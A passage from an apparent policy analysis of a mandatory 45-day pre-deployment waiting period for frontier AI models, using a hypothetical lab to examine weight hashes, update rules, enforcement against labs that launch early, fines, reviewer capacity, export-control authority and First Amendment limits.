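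A matching hash proves that the released weights are identical to the ones the lab filed. It doesn't show that anyone tested the model or that the lab had finished it. A lab could file 20 checkpoints in the first week of March and pick the best one in April. All 20 would have waited long enough, but outside testers would not have known which to examine. A rule might therefore require the lab to name one candidate on the filing date. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the filters and tools around the model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so such a hash might not tell them apart.

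### Updates that restart the clock

On 20 March Larch's staff find a weakness and retrain the model slightly, so its hash no longer matches the filing. If every mismatch restarts the wait, Larch can't launch until 4 May, but if none does, Larch could replace the whole model without waiting again. The law needs a test for which changes restart the wait.

For its own reporting duties, the FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment. The bill's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, adding a feature and publishing the weights, and officials have 180 days to write detailed criteria. If a waiting period used this definition, a lab that had sold a hosted model for months would have to wait again before publishing its weights, which makes sense because it can't withdraw them once they are public.

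The definition fits poorly when extra training makes a model better at hacking but customers keep using it in the same way. Officials could treat the result as a new model, but the bill counts the original training towards the total, so even a tiny update to a model above the threshold would create another model that had to wait.

Another approach would be to restart the clock when training since the filing date exceeds, say, 1 percent of the original computation, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations for Larch 4. The limit would have to apply to the total across all updates, because otherwise ten updates of 0.9 percent each would add 9 percent without a restart. Even then, it would miss changes that take little computation but have large effects, such as further training that removes a model's refusals. The law could therefore also require Larch to run a fixed set of automated tests on the old and new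 versions, and the clock would restart if the new one was clearly more dangerous. These tests would have the weaknesses of any capability test, but they would only have to compare two versions of one model.

After launch, restarting the waiting period costs a lab less, because it can keep selling the old version while the new one waits. A lab that issued an update every month would always have one or two waiting, and its customers would get each one 45 days late.

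### What counts as a launch

Larch will be tempted to earn money from the model before 15 April. The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment is almost the same as California's and has the same exception for access meant mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

If Larch sells a preview to 50 banks on 10 March, that is a launch under this definition. Larch might call the banks testers, so an enforcer would have to check whether they pay, whether they use the model's answers in their ordinary business, and whether they send back test results. Free access for a few security researchers who report what they find would not count as a launch. Access for software maintainers is harder to classify, because they both test the model and use it to repair their own products. The bill handles a similar problem by letting a lab delay publishing its transparency report when it shares a model confidentially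 for security reasons, as long as the Commerce Department gets the report at once. A waiting period could likewise allow early access for maintainers the lab has named to the authority.

Next, Larch might open the model to Europeans through an Irish subsidiary on 5 March. To stop this, even a ban that covered foreign commerce, like the one in Warner's July bill, would also have to bind the subsidiary. It could copy the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts together with them.

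Larch could also give the weights to a small company that publishes them as Finch 1. If the company changed nothing, the hash would match the one Larch filed and reveal the model's origin. Changing even one weight would change the hash, so investigators would have to compare the weights themselves, which stay nearly identical after light editing. Unless they provide otherwise, the bill's emergency orders also cover any model made by modifying the weights of the model they apply to. A waiting period with the same wording would cover Finch 1 even after heavy retraining, if investigators could show where it came from.

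### Finding a breach

An early public launch is hard to hide, since its purpose is to attract customers. A private preview is easier to hide, and the enforcer would probably hear about it from an employee, a customer or a rival. Rivals have the strongest motive to report it, because they lose sales while they wait to release their own models.

Swapping the model is the hardest breach to detect from outside. Larch might file one version and run a better, unfiled one on some of its servers. An inspector could check the hash of the model on randomly chosen servers. If Larch ran the unfiled version on 5 percent of its servers, checking 60 would find at least one of them with a probability of about 95 percent (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), assuming Larch could not steer the inspector towards servers running the filed version or fake the reading. The inspector would need a complete list of Larch's servers and some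 skill, but wouldn't have to judge whether the model was safe.

### Fines large enough to matter

A fine deters an early launch only if it exceeds what the lab expects to gain. Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying. The FRONTIER Act caps fines for breaking its reporting rules at $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation.

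In the following example, two labs launch on the filing date, 45 days early, while their rivals wait. Each is fined $1 million a day. Having the best model on sale raises each lab's sales by 10 percent during those 45 days. The revenue figures are invented.

| | Large lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $60 billion | $600 million |
| Extra sales from the early launch | $740 million | $7.4 million |
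| Fixed fine of $1 million a day | $45 million | $45 million |
| Result under the fixed fine | Gains $695 million | Loses $37.6 million |
| Fine of 0.1 percent of annual revenue a day | $2.7 billion | $27 million |
| Result under the scaled fine | Loses $1.96 billion | Loses $19.6 million |

The scaled fine deters both labs from launching early. The fixed fine is six times what the small lab would gain by doing so, but only a modest expense for the large lab.

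Even the scaled fine could fail to deter an early launch. If a lab thought it had a one-in-four chance of paying, the fine would have to be four times as large to have the same effect. If launching early raised sales by 10 percent, each day would earn the lab about 0.027 percent of annual revenue, so at those odds the daily fine would have to exceed 0.11 percent, slightly more than the rate in the table. If customers stayed and half of the rise in sales lasted another year, the large lab would earn a further $3 billion, and its total gain of about $3.7 billion would exceed the fine.

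The EU's AI Act already ties its fines to revenue. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the large lab, the maximum would be $1.8 billion, enough to cancel the gain during the 45 days but not the gain from customers who stay. The €15 million figure matters for labs with little revenue, for which 3 percent would be a small fine.

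A court could also take away the head start. A lab that launched 45 days early might have to withdraw the model for 90 days. Nobody would need to estimate the lab's extra sales, and its size would not matter much. However, withdrawal would also hurt businesses that had begun to rely on the model, which might make a judge reluctant to order it.

None of these sanctions can undo the publication of weights. A fine takes money from Larch, and a withdrawal order makes it delete its own copy, but people who have downloaded the file keep theirs. A 1979 case described in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) shows how little a court can do once information is public. The government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

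For open-weight models, the law has to work before publication. It could require download sites to check each large file against the register of models in their waiting period and refuse any that match, although a trivial edit or a foreign site would get round the check. Personal penalties for executives might deter a company that could easily afford a fine, but they would do little against a publisher who was abroad or could not be identified.

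### Reviewers who run late

Reviewing models takes far more staff than enforcing a waiting period. The usual example is CAISI's $15 million annual budget. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month if all of them came after its first agreements with labs in August 2024. At that rate, each would have cost roughly $600,000 if CAISI had spent its whole budget on them. It also does other work, so the actual cost is lower, but a thorough check for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks would probably cost more.

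Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year. A June draft of the Great American AI Act, an earlier bill from Obernolte and Trahan, implied about the same sum. Khan argues that a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger constraint than computing power, since testing a model takes far less computing power than training it, and labs can pay staff more. Khan notes that special hiring rules would help CAISI recruit quickly but wouldn't close the pay gap, and that the centre would also need secure computers for classified work.

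If the law has a lapse clause, which lets a lab launch when the reviewer misses its deadline, a shortage of staff can lead to launches without a finished review. For example, suppose a reviewer can examine two models at once and needs 28 days for each, and six labs file on 1 March under a 30-day deadline. The reviewer finishes the first two on 29 March, and the other four labs may launch on 31 March. If the law allows a 30-day extension, as the American AI Security Act might, the reviewer finishes two more on 26 April, but the last two labs may still launch on 30 April. Labs could exploit this by filing in a busy week so that their reviews start late, and whoever set the order of reviews would have considerable power.

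Khan suggests replacing the automatic permission in OpenAI's version of the clause with a time-limited extension. In the example, one extension halves the number of models that go unreviewed. Repeated extensions would get every model reviewed, but the last labs would wait 84 days, and the scheme would become a licensing system with a long queue.

If the law requires only a wait, all six labs launch on 15 April, however many reviews anyone has finished. The authority needs clerks to record filings, engineers to check hashes and servers, and lawyers to pursue breaches. Its workload depends on the number of filings, which would be small at first, since CSIS counted only three models above the American threshold in May 2026. Private auditors could also do much of the work. Sexton warns that auditors paid by labs may become rubber stamps, but comparing two hashes leaves an auditor little room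 for leniency. Enforcing only a wait takes fewer staff than reviewing models, but on 15 April the authority would know that six models had waited and might know nothing else about them.

### The government's authority to impose a wait

A president can direct federal agencies but needs authority from a law to command a private company. Trump's order of 2 June is voluntary for labs and rules out compulsory licensing. A later order might require agencies to buy only models that had completed a 45-day wait. This would put pressure on labs that sell to the government but would not bind other labs. Mark and Scher conclude that compulsory controls on model releases would need new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance.

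The June directive against Anthropic shows how broadly officials can use an existing power. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China, but had never issued one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a commentary opposing the directive, calls the power "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

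The legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, while the directive covered foreign nationals from everywhere. A larger problem is that using a hosted model may not be an export at all. The rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a user who sends a question to Fable 5 never receives its weights or code. Commerce itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release. It could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because giving a foreigner a compiled program does not count as this kind of export under the rules, even though an expert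 can laboriously work back to its source code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's export-control authority at least plausible and thinks it fits model weights best. But a hosted model's weights stay on the lab's servers, so controlling their export would mainly affect the lab's own foreign employees, including some of the people who could repair the model. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such access.

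War on the Rocks reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute the government could plausibly invoke authorized the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide.

Even if the directive was lawful, export law would be a poor basis for a waiting period. Officials have to license each exception, and the law restricts foreigners while Americans may use the model immediately. The rules also exempt software that is already in wide circulation, so they would control little after a lab had published its weights. Congress would have to pass a separate law, and Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process.

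### Free speech and the publication of weights

A statute would still have to comply with the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government stops speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test associated with that case allows a prior restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A fixed waiting period would be very unlikely to meet this test, since it also delays models that nobody thinks are dangerous. Its constitutionality therefore depends largely on whether publishing weights is speech, and on whether a short delay for every covered model is the kind of restraint that courts distrust.

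The closest precedents concern a 1990s rule that required a government licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule because it stopped him from publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal district court sided with him, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, did the same in 1999. The panel protected source code, which programmers read and discuss, but did not extend its ruling to object code, the version a computer runs. The opinion never became binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, agreed that source code is protected speech but said judges must also consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

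Mark and Scher argue that weights resemble object code because they instruct a machine and nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one, whereas engineers do talk about training methods. They therefore think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Both work for organisations concerned with the dangers of AI and favour restrictions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption rules in court, opposes export controls on language models and holds that "code is speech". The Supreme Court has never settled the matter. People can also study, modify and build on published weights, which makes them more useful for communication among researchers than the comparison with object code suggests.

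If weights do count as speech, the next case to consider is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state admitted that the board would have approved it. He won because the scheme lacked protections against a slow or arbitrary censor. From *Freedman* and later cases, Mark and Scher derive four requirements for a licensing scheme: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal.

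Unlike Maryland's scheme, a waiting period has no censor who examines the model and decides whether to allow its release, and the restraint ends automatically. Most of the four protections would therefore be unnecessary. Larch would still need quick access to a court to dispute whether the law covered its model, because a ruling after 15 April would come too late. Under a compulsory review, all four protections would matter. A lapse clause would weaken that review but help the government defend it in court, because it guarantees that the restraint ends promptly.

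Courts are more lenient towards rules that regulate only the time, place or manner of speech, not its content. A 45-day delay is a rule about time, so the government would have to show that it serves an important interest and leaves other ways to communicate, but not that it is the least restrictive method available. Larch could publish papers about its model during the wait, and its future users could keep writing with older models. Mark and Scher report that courts have upheld limits on several kinds of software, including files for making untraceable guns, because the limits were aimed at what the software did.

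The strength of a First Amendment challenge would depend partly on how the rule decides which models to cover. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations applies regardless of what a model will write. A rule that covers models able to explain how to make a biological weapon looks more like a restriction on the content of speech, which must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court allowed a ban on teaching peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups without proof that an attack was near. But a fixed delay for every covered model would be hard to defend as narrowly tailored if most of them turned out to be harmless.

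A waiting period for hosted services would probably survive a court challenge, because the lab is selling a service and publishes neither code nor weights. A waiting period for open-weight releases would be more likely to fail, although delay does the most there to prevent permanent mistakes. A university that published weights for research would have the strongest case against the law, since Bernstein's work was also academic. Such a case is unlikely for now because training a model with 10²⁶ operations is so expensive.

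### Exemptions and favouritism

Suppose that on 20 March, attackers begin to exploit a flaw in widely used hospital software. Larch 4 can write a repair and older models can't, but its waiting period has 26 days left. A law without exemptions would keep the model from the people who could use it to fix the flaw. A law that let an official waive the wait would solve this problem, but the official could also use waivers to help friends.

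In June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick made an exception that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again and attached a list of their names, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. A list is quick to write, but it gives companies left off it no criteria for qualifying. Rozenshtein notes that before Anthropic received the directive, Amodei had asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" in any law that let the government block a model.

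The law could limit the authority's discretion in several ways. It could exempt users instead of the lab, so that the maintainers of the hospital software could use any model still in its waiting period that might help. If Larch alone received the exemption, it would gain 26 days of publicity and contacts while an equally capable rival waited. Banning the lab from charging more than cost would remove most of its remaining advantage. The exemption could also expire after, say, 14 days unless the authority renewed it. The FRONTIER Act requires a final emergency order that restricts a model to come with a written statement of facts and reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. The law could require the same for an exemption.

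The most important part of an emergency exemption is what triggers it. If an official can declare an emergency at will, companies will lobby for one before important launches. The law could instead rely on an event that the official doesn't control, such as the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, adding a flaw to its public catalogue of vulnerabilities under attack. This would miss emergencies that nobody foresaw, such as a disease outbreak in which a new model might help with drug research.

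A broad waiver power would also make the law harder to defend in court. Mark and Scher quote the Supreme Court's warning about licensing laws that place "unbridled discretion" in an official's hands. A wait that applies to everyone has a good chance of counting as a neutral rule about time, but if the Commerce Secretary could lift it for any lab he chose, a judge would have reason to treat it as a licensing law.
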